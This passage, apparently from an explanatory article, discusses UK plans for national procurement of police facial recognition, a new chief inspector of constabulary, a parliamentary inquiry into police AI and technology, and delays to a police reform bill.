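The two subjects are more closely connected than either group's arguments suggest. The white paper would have the National Police Service buy technology for forces across the country. Forces that have never used live facial recognition might then find it easier to start, and a fault in one product could affect all forces at once, but a regulator would have fewer systems to inspect. The local commands will let communities help set priorities, but residents who dislike the cameras may find that they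 were bought nationally.

Oversight of the police is changing too. Sir Andy Marsh, who proposed using AI to identify the 1,000 men most dangerous to women and girls, has succeeded Cooke as chief inspector. He knows the technology well, which should help him inspect it, but he may also have to judge tools he promoted in his last job.

On 25 November, the Home Affairs Committee's *Technology in Policing* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether police technology, including AI, delivers what its supporters promise. The committee notes that an attempt to modernise the Police National Database, which holds the custody photographs, failed to meet standards of "time, cost and quality" and was abandoned. Most of the inquiry's questions are about savings, procurement and efficiency, but one is about what governance would keep police technology proportionate and maintain public confidence. The deadline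 for evidence is 3 February 2027.

Mahmood told peers in July that the police reform bill would come "later this year", and in September she said the drafting was well under way, but on 17 November Webster was still waiting for the government to introduce it. Shaw saw no immediate prospect of legislation for mergers, and noted that an election in 2028 could end them. If ministers keep the facial recognition rules in the same bill as the mergers, a long fight over force boundaries could also delay the watchdog, and police forces would meanwhile go on using the cameras under the old rules.
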